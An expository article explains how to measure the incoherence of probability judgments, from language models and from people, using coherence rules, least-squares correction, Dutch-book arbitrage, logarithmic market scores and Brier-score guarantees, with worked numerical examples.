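# Measuring AI beliefs by how far their probability judgments are from coherence

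## Credences, coherence and accuracy

A set of probability judgments is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance and a dry day a 50% chance is incoherent, because exactly one of the two will happen, so their probabilities must add up to 100%, not 120%. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give incoherent probabilities. One reason, according to Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, is that people usually ask forecasting systems built on these models each question separately, so nothing keeps the answers consistent with one another.

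Researchers who study human judgment can correct a person's incoherent answers by replacing them with the nearest coherent set. They use the distance between the two sets as a score, which they can calculate without knowing the true answers. For example, they can check today whether a forecast about 2028 is coherent with the same forecaster's other answers, even though they can't check its accuracy until 2028.

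### Credences and how to get them from a model

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, given as a number from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of an author who is fairly confident of living until the next conference presentation and less confident that it will go well. Philosophers disagree about what credences are. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) distinguish the view that credences are real mental states that help explain what an agent does from the view that they are numbers an observer works out from the agent's choices. Whether language models have credences at all is also disputed, but researchers can test the models' probability judgments for coherence without settling that question.

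Elicitation is the procedure for obtaining a probability from a person or a model. There are four main ways to elicit probabilities from language models, and each rests on its own assumption.

The simplest method is to ask the model. In Keeling and Street's example, a researcher asks how confident the model is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and records the reply "75%" as 0.75. This works with any model that takes text, and as *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) points out, it lets the model reason before it gives a number. But Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) note in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a stated number is only as good as the model's ability to inspect its own uncertainty and express it numerically. The reply is also partly random, because a language model draws each token (a word or a piece of a word) from a probability distribution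 over its whole vocabulary. The same question could therefore have produced a number other than 75%.

Those token probabilities can themselves serve as the measurement. The researcher gives the model the statement that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, asks "True or false?", and reads off the probability of "True" as the next token. Researchers usually divide this by the combined probability of "True" and "False", so that the two add to 1. Yuan and colleagues do the same with "yes" and "no". This assumes that the probability of a word coming next can stand for the probability that a proposition is true, and Keeling and Street show why that is awkward. The model might also have said "sure" or "absolutely", so those have to count towards "yes". It gives a little probability to irrelevant words such as "triangle", which have to be excluded. It might also answer "probably" or "unsure", which are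 relevant but mean neither yes nor no. If the model gives 70% to "yes" and 12% to "probably", it is unclear what single number should represent its credence.

The probability of a whole sentence as a string of words measures how likely the wording is, rather than how likely the sentence is to be true, so a clumsy true sentence can score very low. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, observe that some commercial services do not return token probabilities, so researchers often have to rely on probabilities the model states or on repeated sampling.

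Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question many times and counting how often it gives each answer. If 100 runs of "Who directed *Fight Club*?" give Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, this method puts the model's confidence in Fincher at about 0.4. This treats the randomness in how a model produces text as a proxy for its uncertainty about the world. Matta and colleagues call this assumption "sampling faithfulness" and say that studies usually leave it unstated. It could easily fail, since a speaker who thought Fincher 70% likely and always gave a best guess would say "Fincher" all 100 times.

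The shares also depend on settings that the researcher picks. The temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before each draw, and other settings exclude unlikely tokens. Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary choice is to use the temperature from training, typically 1, and exclude no tokens. Even then, they say, nobody has explained why the shares should match credences.

A probe uses a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes a sentence, instead of its answers. Researchers give the model statements that they know to be true or false, record the activations, and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. Given a new statement, the classifier returns a number between 0 and 1. This method assumes that the classifier has found what the model takes to be true, rather than something that merely correlates with truth in the training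 statements. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that such probes may track likelihood instead of belief.

The labels used to train a probe matter too. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained their probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree with one another, which is different from predicting whether an answer is true. They also criticize earlier studies for often treating stated confidence, probes and sampling as interchangeable. These methods rest on such different assumptions that there is no reason to expect in advance that they are interchangeable.

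### The rules that related judgments must obey

Take a finite list of possibilities, exactly one of which holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three requirements for credences over them. No possibility gets less than zero, the credences add to 1, and the credence in any proposition is the total for the possibilities in which it is true. The rules that researchers actually check follow from these, plus the definition of conditional probability:

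- Complements: an event and its negation add to 1. A model that gives 0.5 to Trump being elected and 0.7 to someone else being elected breaks the rule.
- Exhaustive alternatives: if exactly one of several events must happen, their probabilities add to 1. A football match that a forecaster calls 0.5 for a home win and 0.2 for a draw leaves 0.3 for an away win.
- Implication: if A implies B, then A cannot be more probable than B. A die that lands on six has landed on an even number, so "six" cannot get more than "even".
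- Conjunction: "A and B" cannot be more probable than either one alone, nor less probable than P(A) + P(B) − 1. With rain at 0.8 and wind at 0.7, rain and wind together must lie between 0.5 and 0.7.
- Conditional probability: P(A and B) equals P(A) times P(B given A). If a candidate has a 0.5 chance of the nomination and a 0.6 chance of the presidency once nominated, the chance of both is 0.3.

The Trump example comes from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), which tests forecasters against ten rules of this kind. The die example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism*. Another of the ten rules is that two wordings of the same question must get the same probability. This rule is worth stating, obvious as it sounds, because a person can usually tell that two wordings are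 equivalent, but a model answering in separate sessions never has both in its input.

Suppose exactly one of three candidates, A, B and C, must win a seat. A forecaster judges each candidate separately and gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.4 and C 0.3. These probabilities add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so the judgments are incoherent.

It is hard to say which number causes the incoherence, because any two of them are coherent together and the problem appears only with all three. For example, 0.5 and 0.4 leave 0.1 for C, and 0.4 and 0.3 leave 0.3 for A. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, point out that incoherence generally depends on which events one asks about. On their measure, adding events can raise incoherence or leave it unchanged, but can never lower it, so a forecaster may look coherent only because they were asked about too few events.

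### Atoms and the coherent set

Checking rules one at a time gets clumsy when many events overlap. A more general method starts from atoms, the most specific outcomes that the judged events together distinguish. Exactly one atom occurs. In the three-outcome case, the atoms are A, B and C.

Election margins make a slightly richer example, which Yuan and colleagues use to introduce the problem. A forecaster judges two events: that a candidate wins by at least 1% of the vote, and that the same candidate wins by at least 5%. Between them these events distinguish three atoms:

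| Event | Wins by 5% or more | Wins by 1% up to 5% | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins by at least 1% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wins by at least 5% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the table that Andrews and Sarkar call the incidence matrix, M, each row is an event and each column is an atom. A 1 means that the event happens if that atom occurs. The list π gives each atom's share of a total probability of 1, which can be divided in any way. The probability of each event is the sum of the shares in the columns where its row has a 1, so the list of event probabilities is p = Mπ. The coherent set contains every p that some π can produce.

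Suppose the forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to a win by at least 1% and 0.7 to a win by at least 5%. The second row requires the first atom to have probability 0.7. The first row then requires the middle atom to have probability −0.1, which is impossible, so the pair lies outside the coherent set. The pair also violates the implication rule, but the method detects the incoherence from the table alone, without anyone having to spot the implication.

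The number of events can grow much faster than the number of atoms. Andrews and Sarkar divide a stock's next-day return into four ranges, which are the atoms, and build 14 events from them, leaving out the impossible one and the certain one. A model's probabilities for these 14 events are coherent only if there are four non-negative numbers, one for each atom, that add to 1 and give each event's probability when summed over its atoms.

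Each column of the table uses ones and zeros to record which events are true if that atom occurs. The coherent set consists of all the weighted averages of these columns. For A, B and C, the columns are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and their weighted averages form a triangle in three-dimensional space, made up of all the non-negative triples that add to 1. The judgments (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) are a point a short way off this triangle. This description fits conditional probabilities less well, because their rule multiplies two judgments instead of adding them.

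### Accuracy and calibration are different things

Andrews and Sarkar give a good example of how weak a requirement coherence is. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent, because all of the forecaster's probabilities come from one distribution, which assigns probability 1 to that absurd outcome.

The Brier score is the usual way to compare such a forecaster's accuracy with that of others. For a single event, the score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. Scores for several questions are either averaged or summed, and it helps to check which. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) sums over all the categories of an event, so a forecast of rain counts once for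 "rain" and again for "no rain", and the score runs from 0 to 2. Most work on language models, including Yuan and colleagues' work, averages over yes-or-no events, and the score runs from 0 to 1.

Forecasters minimize their expected score by stating the probability they believe. If an event has probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Brier wanted this property because he worried that weather forecasters would otherwise start "playing the system" instead of saying what they expected.

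Coherence alone does not determine which of two forecasters is more accurate. Suppose C wins the seat. A coherent forecaster who was certain of A, and stated 1, 0 and 0, has an average Brier score of (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. The incoherent forecaster, who stated 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, does much better, with a score of (0.25 + 0.16 + 0.49)/3, or 0.30. If A had won, the coherent forecaster would have scored a perfect 0 and the incoherent one about 0.17.

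Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that, for example, events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Brier reports a set of 85 rain forecasts that were not calibrated. When the forecast probability was 80% or higher, it rained only half the time.

Good calibration is not enough either. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. A forecaster who said 0.3 every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but would not have helped anyone decide on which of those occasions to carry an umbrella. On Brier's summed scale, this forecaster scores 0.42, against 0.19 for the real forecasts, which varied with the weather. A low Brier score alone does not show how much a model knows about any particular question, so *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses the base rate as a baseline.

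In a standard decomposition, which Murphy published in 1973, the Brier score equals calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate cases with different outcome rates, and uncertainty depends only on how evenly the outcomes split. The constant forecaster has no calibration error and no resolution, so its score is just the uncertainty, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Brier's own figure was 0.42, twice as large, because he counted both categories. So one forecaster can have a lower calibration error than another and still have a worse Brier score, as *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) also notes.

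A model can be calibrated without being coherent. Matta and colleagues consider a model that assigns its overall success rate to every answer it gives. If 60% of its answers are right, it assigns each one a probability of 0.6 and is perfectly calibrated. But if it gives two incompatible answers when asked the same question twice, their probabilities add up to 1.2. Its calibration is also fragile, because 0.6 is far too high for the answers that are wrong.

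If a set of probability estimates is incoherent, they cannot all be right. For the seat, at least one of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 must differ from the true probability, and we can know this before the election. Two questions remain about language models. The first is whether moving a model's estimates to the nearest coherent set makes them more accurate. The second is whether incoherence is a sign that the model's beliefs are unstable or that it has no beliefs at all.

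## Measuring the distance from coherence

Both the nearest coherent judgments and the distance to them depend on what counts as close.

### Finding the nearest coherent judgments

Given the forecaster's judgments p and the incidence matrix M for the judged events, the calculation finds the probability distribution π over the atoms that brings the event probabilities Mπ as close as possible to p. The list Mπ is the corrected estimate. Mathematicians call this step projection, and researchers on human judgment call it "coherentization".

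In the contest for the seat, each candidate's victory is both an event and an atom, so Mπ is π. The judgments 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 add up to 1.2, so they must fall by a total of 0.2 to be coherent. The usual choice is least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared changes. Squaring penalizes one large change more than several small ones with the same total. Taking 0.1 from each of two candidates gives a sum of 0.02, while taking 0.067 from each of the three gives 0.013, the smallest possible. The judgments then become 0.433, 0.333 and 0.233.

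There are several ways to report the size of this move. The Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is 0.115. The root-mean-square change, which averages the squares before taking the root, is 0.067. All three changes are equal, so the largest is also 0.067, and they total 0.2.

Splitting the excess equally fails when it would push a probability below zero. If the judgments for A, B and C were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.02, their sum would be 0.42 too high, and subtracting 0.14 from each would leave C at −0.12. Least squares instead sets C to zero and subtracts 0.2 from both A and B, leaving them at 0.7 and 0.3.

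The same calculation works when events overlap. In the earlier election example, the forecaster gave 0.6 to a win by at least 1% and 0.7 to a win by at least 5%. The nearest coherent judgments are 0.65 for both, which assigns 0.65 to the atom "wins by 5% or more", 0 to "wins by 1% up to 5%" and 0.35 to "anything else".

Many people would instead divide each of the three candidates' probabilities by 1.2. This proportional rescaling gives 0.417, 0.333 and 0.25. It lowers the favorite's probability more and the outsider's less than least squares does, and its Euclidean distance is slightly longer, at 0.118. The rescaled probabilities are the nearest coherent ones under a generalized form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares probabilities by their ratios instead of their differences. The choice of method matters most for unlikely events. If the original probabilities are 0.9, 0.5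 and 0.02, rescaling gives C a probability of 0.014, while least squares gives it 0.

Both results are coherent, so coherence alone can't show which correction is better. One advantage of least squares is that it can never increase the total squared error, as the next section explains.

### Dutch books and the largest change

Another way to measure incoherence is by how much money a bettor could make from it. The forecaster's probabilities serve as prices, so if it gives an event a probability of 0.4, a bet that pays $1 if the event happens costs 40 cents. The forecaster has to buy or sell at that price, whichever the bettor wants. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that loses money for the forecaster whatever happens.

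The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a finite list of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey had already mentioned in passing that people who violate the probability axioms are open to Dutch books.

The easy half of the theorem is that if the prices all come from one distribution, no combination of bets can win in every atom, because every bet has an expected profit of zero under that distribution. The other half is that any list outside the coherent set is open to a Dutch book. Andrews (2026) stresses in *Revealed Rationality* that having both halves is useful in practice. A search for the best Dutch book covers everything that coherence requires of the given answers, so a model that passes can't fail another coherence test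 on the same answers.

The arbitrage profit is the largest sure profit a bettor can make per unit staked. It is measured per unit because the bettor could otherwise double the profit by doubling every bet. In an appendix, Andrews and Sarkar prove that the arbitrage profit equals the judgments' distance from coherence, which is the smallest amount such that changing each judgment by no more than that amount can make them all coherent.

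1. Let bᵢ be the stake on event i, with a negative stake meaning that the bettor sells. In atom j the bettor wins Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ). The bettor wants to make the worst of these results as good as possible while keeping the total stake, Σᵢ |bᵢ|, at 1 or less.
2. Replace the worst atom with the worst distribution π over atoms. The expected winnings are then Σᵢ bᵢ((Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ). This doesn't alter the worst case, because an average can't be lower than its lowest member, and π can put all its weight on the worst atom.
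3. Reverse the order, so that π comes first and the bettor chooses stakes in response. The minimax theorem guarantees the same answer, because the winnings are linear in the stakes and in π, and both vary over closed, bounded, convex sets.
4. With π fixed, each event has a gap between (Mπ)ᵢ and the price pᵢ. The bettor does best by staking everything on the event with the largest gap, and wins exactly that gap.

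What remains is to choose the π that makes the largest gap as small as possible:

arbitrage profit = min over π of maxᵢ |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ|

We can check this with the three candidates. The bettor sells one third of a bet on each and collects (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3)/3 = 0.4. Exactly one candidate wins, so the bettor pays out one third and keeps 0.067, which equals the largest single change from the least-squares correction. No other bets can do better, because 0.433, 0.333 and 0.233 are coherent prices within 0.067 of the forecaster's. The bettor would expect to break even at those prices, and the forecaster's prices improve on them by at most 0.067 per unit staked.

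Sometimes the bettor has to buy as well as sell. In one set of answers that Andrews and Sarkar collected, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighboring ranges of a stock's return and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. A bettor who buys one third of a bet on each narrow range and sells one third of a bet on the combined range earns about 0.011, wherever the return falls.

The equivalence also shows how much incoherence rounding could cause. If a forecaster with coherent beliefs reports whole percentages, rounding moves each probability by at most 0.005, so it can't create an arbitrage profit above 0.005.

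Other limits on the stakes correspond to other distances. If the bettor can stake up to 1 on each event separately, the sure profit on the three candidates is 0.2, the total of the changes. If the squares of the stakes can total at most 1, the profit is the Euclidean distance, 0.115. *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and Finger, 2015) connects distance measures and Dutch-book measures in this way, so choosing a measure mostly means choosing how to limit the bets.

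### A market whose prices move

Paleka and colleagues prevent unlimited profits differently, by having the bettor trade with a logarithmic market maker, a dealer whose prices move as people trade. A bettor who moves an event's price from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't, where log is the natural logarithm. The incoherence score is the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee by choosing new prices.

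Suppose a forecaster gives 0.7 to one wording of a question and 0.4 to another with the same meaning. The trader moves both prices to 0.555. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.232 on the first wording and gains 0.327 on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains 0.394 on the first and loses 0.299 on the second. The profit is about 0.095 either way. Any common price between 0.529 and 0.576 would guarantee some profit, but 0.555 guarantees the most.

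For an event with stated probability p and its negation with stated probability q, Paleka and colleagues derive the formula

score = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

If the judgments are coherent, then q = 1 − p, the two square roots are p and 1 − p, and the score is −2 log 1, or zero. If p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the score is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as their threshold for failing a check. They compare this to a forecaster whose probabilities for the Republican and Democratic candidates for US president add up to 110%.

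For 0.5 and 0.51, the score is only about 0.0001. The excess over 1 is a tenth as large as for the previous pair and the score is a hundredth as large, so for small errors the score behaves like a squared distance. The arbitrage profit is 0.05 for the first pair and 0.005 for the second. A logarithmic score of 0.01 and an arbitrage profit of 0.05 can therefore describe the same answers.

The logarithmic score also penalizes errors more when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. If a forecaster gives 0.89 to an event and 0.01 to its negation, the sum is off from 1 by 0.1, the same as for 0.5 and 0.6. But the score is 0.057, more than five times as high, because logarithms depend on ratios. The 0.01 for the negation implies 0.99 for the event, or odds of 99 to 1, while the stated 0.89 means odds of about 8 to 1. For 0.5 and 0.6, the two implied odds are 1 to 1 and 2 to 3, which are much closer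 together. A forecaster who is certain of both an event and its negation gets an infinite score.

Whether a measure should give more weight to differences near 0 and 1 depends on its use. The difference between a 1% and an 11% chance of a reactor accident matters more than the difference between a 50% and a 60% chance that a coin lands heads. But with this weighting, a model that assigns probabilities of 0 or 1 without good reason can dominate an average score.

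The trader's best prices are also a coherence adjustment. They multiply every candidate's odds by the same factor, giving about 0.427, 0.332 and 0.242 for the three candidates. For A and C, these prices lie between the least-squares and proportional corrections. The guaranteed profit is 0.029.

Paleka and colleagues also define a second score, which assumes the forecaster estimates each probability by counting outcomes in a random sample. It divides the violation by the standard deviation that such sampling would produce. Estimates vary less when an event is nearly certain or nearly impossible, so this score also penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. It is about 0.14 for the pair 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.30 for the pair 0.89 and 0.01.

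### Why scores are hard to compare

A score is hard to interpret without knowing which events it covers. Like the arbitrage profit, the Euclidean distance and the total change can't fall when events are added, because any correction of the longer list also corrects the shorter one. An average can fall, however. If the forecaster also gives 0.767 to "A or B wins", the probability that the corrected estimates already imply, the Euclidean distance remains 0.115 but the root-mean-square change drops from 0.067 to 0.058. Adding easy questions could therefore make a forecaster look more coherent on this measure.

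The measures can also rank forecasters differently. Suppose Ann judges ten unrelated events and their negations, and gives every pair 0.5 and 0.6. Bob gives 0.5 and 0.62 to one pair and is coherent on the other nine. Bob has the higher arbitrage profit, 0.06 against Ann's 0.05, because the bettor puts everything on the worst conflict. But Ann has the higher Euclidean distance, 0.22 against Bob's 0.08. Arbitrage profit measures the worst conflict well but gives almost no information about how widespread conflicts are.

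The total change has a different drawback. It often does not pick out a single corrected estimate. For example, taking the whole 0.2 from candidate A gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which by this measure is as close to the original judgments as the equal split.

Researchers can also give some judgments more weight. If changes to A's probability count double in the least-squares sum, A moves half as far as the others, and the corrected estimates are 0.46, 0.32 and 0.22. This weighting makes sense if there is independent reason to trust the judgment about A. But anyone who chose the weights after seeing the answers could use them to raise or lower the score. In *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, Kato (2026) therefore fixes the weights in advance according to each question's role and makes them add up to 1.

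The distance also depends on the list of atoms. Suppose a forecaster gives the three candidates probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. These are incoherent if one of the three must win, but coherent if a fourth candidate is running. An extra atom adds a column to M, which can enlarge the coherent set but never shrink it, so it can't increase the distance. Kato similarly warns that leaving out a logical relation weakens a test, while including a false one makes the test refute the wrong thing. Such relations are often unclear in questions from the news, which may not specify what happens if an election is postponed.

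The number of possible outcomes also affects the scale. If probabilities that should add to 1 add to 1.2, splitting the excess equally takes 0.067 from each of three outcomes but only 0.02 from each of ten. Computation is also a problem because the number of atoms can grow quickly. Thirty yes-or-no events with no logical connections have 2³⁰ atoms, or more than a billion. Andrews notes that the program for finding the best Dutch book runs in polynomial time, but its running time is polynomial in the number of atoms as well as the number of events.

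Researchers who ask a model the same questions repeatedly can either average the answers and then measure the distance, or measure the distance for each set of answers and then average the distances. Averaging the answers first can lower the arbitrage profit but never raise it, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In an extreme example from Kato, a predictor always correctly gives an event a probability of 0 or 1, but always gives its negation 0.5. If the event happens half the time, the average answers are 0.5 and 0.5, which are coherent. Yet every individual pair is incoherent, with an average weighted distance of 0.25. Both answers are also calibrated by the usual standard, so the distance doesn't measure ordinary calibration error.

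Andrews adds that researchers should give the model the same role in every question, such as weather forecaster. It isn't clear that a model should give the same probabilities when it plays different characters, so a conflict between those probabilities might not count as incoherence.

### Conditional probabilities

So far, all the coherent sets have been convex, meaning that the average of two coherent lists is also coherent. This guarantees a single least-squares correction, which standard software can find reliably. With conditional probabilities, the set is no longer convex, because their rule multiplies two of the judgments.

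Suppose one forecaster gives a candidate a 0.2 chance of the nomination, a 0.2 chance of the presidency if nominated, and a 0.04 chance of both. Another gives 0.8, 0.8 and 0.64. Both forecasts are coherent because the third number is the product of the first two. Their averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.34, which are incoherent because 0.5 times 0.5 is 0.25. When the set of coherent forecasts is curved like this, an incoherent forecast may have several nearest coherent points, and a search for the nearest may stop at a correction that is better than its neighbors but not the best available.

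*Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) measures the inconsistency of a set of conditional probabilities by the smallest change to the stated numbers that makes them consistent. Such a change always exists because at least one assignment of numbers is always consistent.

Another response is to use bets. De Finetti handled conditional probabilities with called-off bets. For example, a bet that a candidate will win the presidency if nominated returns everyone's money if the candidate isn't nominated. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) also uses called-off bets.

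Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to the nomination, 0.6 to the presidency given the nomination, and 0.4 to both, which should be 0.3. A bettor can sell a full bet on both at 0.4, buy a full called-off bet at 0.6, and buy 0.6 of a bet on the nomination at 0.5:

| Outcome | Bet on both | Called-off bet | Bet on nomination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nomination | +0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Nomination only | +0.4 | −0.6 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
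| Nomination and presidency | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

The stakes add up to 2.6, so the profit per unit staked is about 0.038. Finding these bets is still a linear problem, because the forecaster's 0.6 is a fixed price. But the profit no longer equals the distance from coherence, since at least one of the three numbers has to move by about 0.047 to make them coherent. A study that includes conditional questions therefore has to state whether it is reporting a betting profit or a change in the judgments.

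The logarithmic market also works for this case. Paleka and colleagues have the trader set prices for the nomination, for the presidency given the nomination, and for winning both, where the third price must equal the product of the first two. Here the trader's best prices are 0.535, 0.652 and 0.348, and the score is 0.011.

### Degrees of incoherence in philosophy and statistics

De Finetti's theorem only divides judgments into coherent and incoherent ones, so a person who is off by 0.001 falls in the same category as one who is certain of contradictions. This is unhelpful if nearly everyone is incoherent. Several statisticians and philosophers have tried to define degrees of incoherence.

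Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, treat a bet as an investment by both sides and divide the sure loss by the amount invested. If the bettor sells the forecaster a $1 bet on each of the three candidates, the forecaster puts up $1.20 and the bettor puts up the other $1.80 of the $3 at stake. The forecaster is sure to lose $0.20. Dividing this loss by the forecaster's own money gives a rate of loss of 0.167, and dividing it by the bettor's money gives a rate of profit of 0.111. Dividing it by the whole $3 gives the familiar 0.067.

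The choice of denominator can change how two sets of judgments compare. In their 1999 paper, Schervish and colleagues compare the judgments 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 with 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 for three outcomes, exactly one of which must occur. Both lists add up to 1.5. The bettor's best rate of profit against the first list is 1/3, using all three outcomes. Against the second it is 3/7, leaving out the third outcome because it would tie up a lot of the bettor's own money for little gain. The arbitrage profit is 1/6 for both lists.

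Another approach is to start from what any sensible measure should do. De Bona and Finger show that no measure can satisfy all of three requirements that seem harmless. The measure should be zero exactly when the judgments are consistent, it should change smoothly as the judgments change, and it should stay the same if one removes a judgment that is not part of any minimal conflict. A minimal conflict is an inconsistent group of judgments that becomes consistent if any one of them is dropped.

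The contest for the seat shows why. Suppose the forecaster gives A 0.51, B 0.51 and C 0.3. A and B conflict because they add up to 1.02, while C doesn't conflict with either of them alone. The only minimal conflict is therefore between A and B, so by the third requirement, removing C must leave the score unchanged. As A and B are gradually lowered to 0.5, their conflict disappears, so the score should fall to zero. But the three judgments then add up to 1.3, so the score can't be zero. The requirements therefore can't all be met, and distance measures give up the third. This seems the right choice, because C's 0.3 contributed to the incoherence from the start. The example also counts against measuring incoherence by looking for minimal conflicts one at a time.

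The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel go further and use distance to judge rationality. On their view, if Ann's credences are closer to coherence than Bob's, Ann's are to that extent more rational. Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, objects that such a ranking can depend on luck. If two people respond to the same evidence in the same way, he argues, the evidence alone shouldn't reverse our judgment of who is more rational.

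His example is a coin with an unknown chance θ of landing tails. Each agent spreads credence over the possible values of θ, and a coherent spread has a total of 1. Agent A's credence is 1/(1 − θ), which has an infinite total. Agent B's is 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which has a total of π, or about 3.14. Both are incoherent, but A is much further from coherence. They toss the coin once and update by Bayes' rule, multiplying their credences by θ after tails or by 1 − θ after heads. After tails, A's total is still infinite and B's is about 1.57. After heads, A's credence is 1 for every θ, so its total is 1 and A is coherent, while B's total is again about 1.57, which makes B the less coherent of the two.

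An obvious objection is that Babic leaves out the step that normally ends Bayes' rule, which rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Without it, even a coherent person's numbers would usually stop adding up to 1. Babic answers that rescaling would erase the incoherence the measure is supposed to track. If everyone rescales, it matters only whether the total is finite, and the degree of incoherence makes no difference. Another objection is that people should correct their credences before they update. Babic replies that A can't do this, because no rescaling turns an infinite total into 1, and that statisticians routinely start from spreads with infinite totals and get sensible results.

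These infinite totals have no counterpart in a finite list of stated probabilities, so one might hope that the problem disappears there. It doesn't. Suppose two forecasters each give 0.5 to a good poll and 0.5 to a bad one for some candidate, and also judge the combinations of poll and result:

| Judgment | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Good poll and win | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Good poll and loss | 0.20 | 0.25 |
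| Bad poll and win | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Bad poll and loss | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Before the poll, Ann is less coherent than Bob, with an arbitrage profit of 0.067 against his 0.025. After the poll, each of them divides their probabilities for the relevant combinations by 0.5, as the definition of conditional probability requires. Bob gives 0.6 to a win and 0.5 to a loss whether the poll is good or bad. If it is good, Ann gives 0.6 and 0.4, which makes her perfectly coherent and so more coherent than Bob. If it is bad, she gives 0.8 and 0.6, which makes her less coherent than he is.

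The reversal happened because all of Ann's incoherence concerned what would follow a bad poll, and a good poll made those judgments irrelevant. The distance measured each set of judgments correctly both times, so the example is a problem for using it to rank people's rationality, but not for using it to measure how far a set of answers is from coherence. Babic himself accepts the practical argument for approximate coherence, that people who are closer to coherence have less to lose from a Dutch book.

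## What moving to the nearest coherent judgments guarantees

Replacing incoherent judgments with the nearest coherent ones, by least squares, lowers their total squared error whatever happens. The total falls by at least the square of the Euclidean distance moved. In the contest for the seat, the forecaster's 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 become 0.433, 0.333 and 0.233. The distance is 0.115, and its square is 0.0133:

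| Winner | Total squared error before | Total squared error after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5000 | 0.4867 | 0.0133 |
| B | 0.7000 | 0.6867 | 0.0133 |
| C | 0.9000 | 0.8867 | 0.0133 |

### Why the total falls

Once the votes are counted, the outcomes of the three events form a list of ones and zeros, such as (1, 0, 0) if A wins. This list is a column of the incidence matrix, so it belongs to the coherent set. The total squared error is the squared distance from the judgments to that column. Because the coherent set is convex, the adjustment brings the judgments closer to all three columns, so it reduces the error whichever candidate wins.

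Here p stands for the original judgments, c for the nearest coherent judgments, and v for the column for the actual outcome. Bars stand for length, and a dot between two lists means multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results.

1. Both c and v are coherent, and the set is convex, so every point on the straight line between them is coherent too. The point a fraction t of the way along is c + t(v − c).
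2. None of these points is closer to p than c is, so |p − c|² − 2t(p − c)·(v − c) + t²|v − c|² is at least |p − c|².
3. Cancelling |p − c|² and dividing by t leaves 2(p − c)·(v − c) ≤ t|v − c|². This holds for every t above zero, however small, so (p − c)·(v − c) can't be positive.
4. The original error |p − v|² equals |p − c|² + |c − v|² − 2(p − c)·(v − c). The last term can only add to the total, so |c − v|² ≤ |p − v|² − |p − c|².

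Moving to the nearest coherent judgments sometimes reduces the total error by more than the squared distance. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives an example in which event E can't happen without event F, but a forecaster gives E 0.95 and F only 0.55. The nearest coherent judgments are 0.75 for both, and the squared distance is 0.08. The total error falls by exactly 0.08 if both events happen or neither does, but by 0.48 if F happens without E. The corrected judgments give that last outcome a probability of zero. The error falls by exactly the squared distance in any outcome to which they give a positive probability, because the expected fall under the corrected probabilities equals the squared distance and the fall is never smaller than that.

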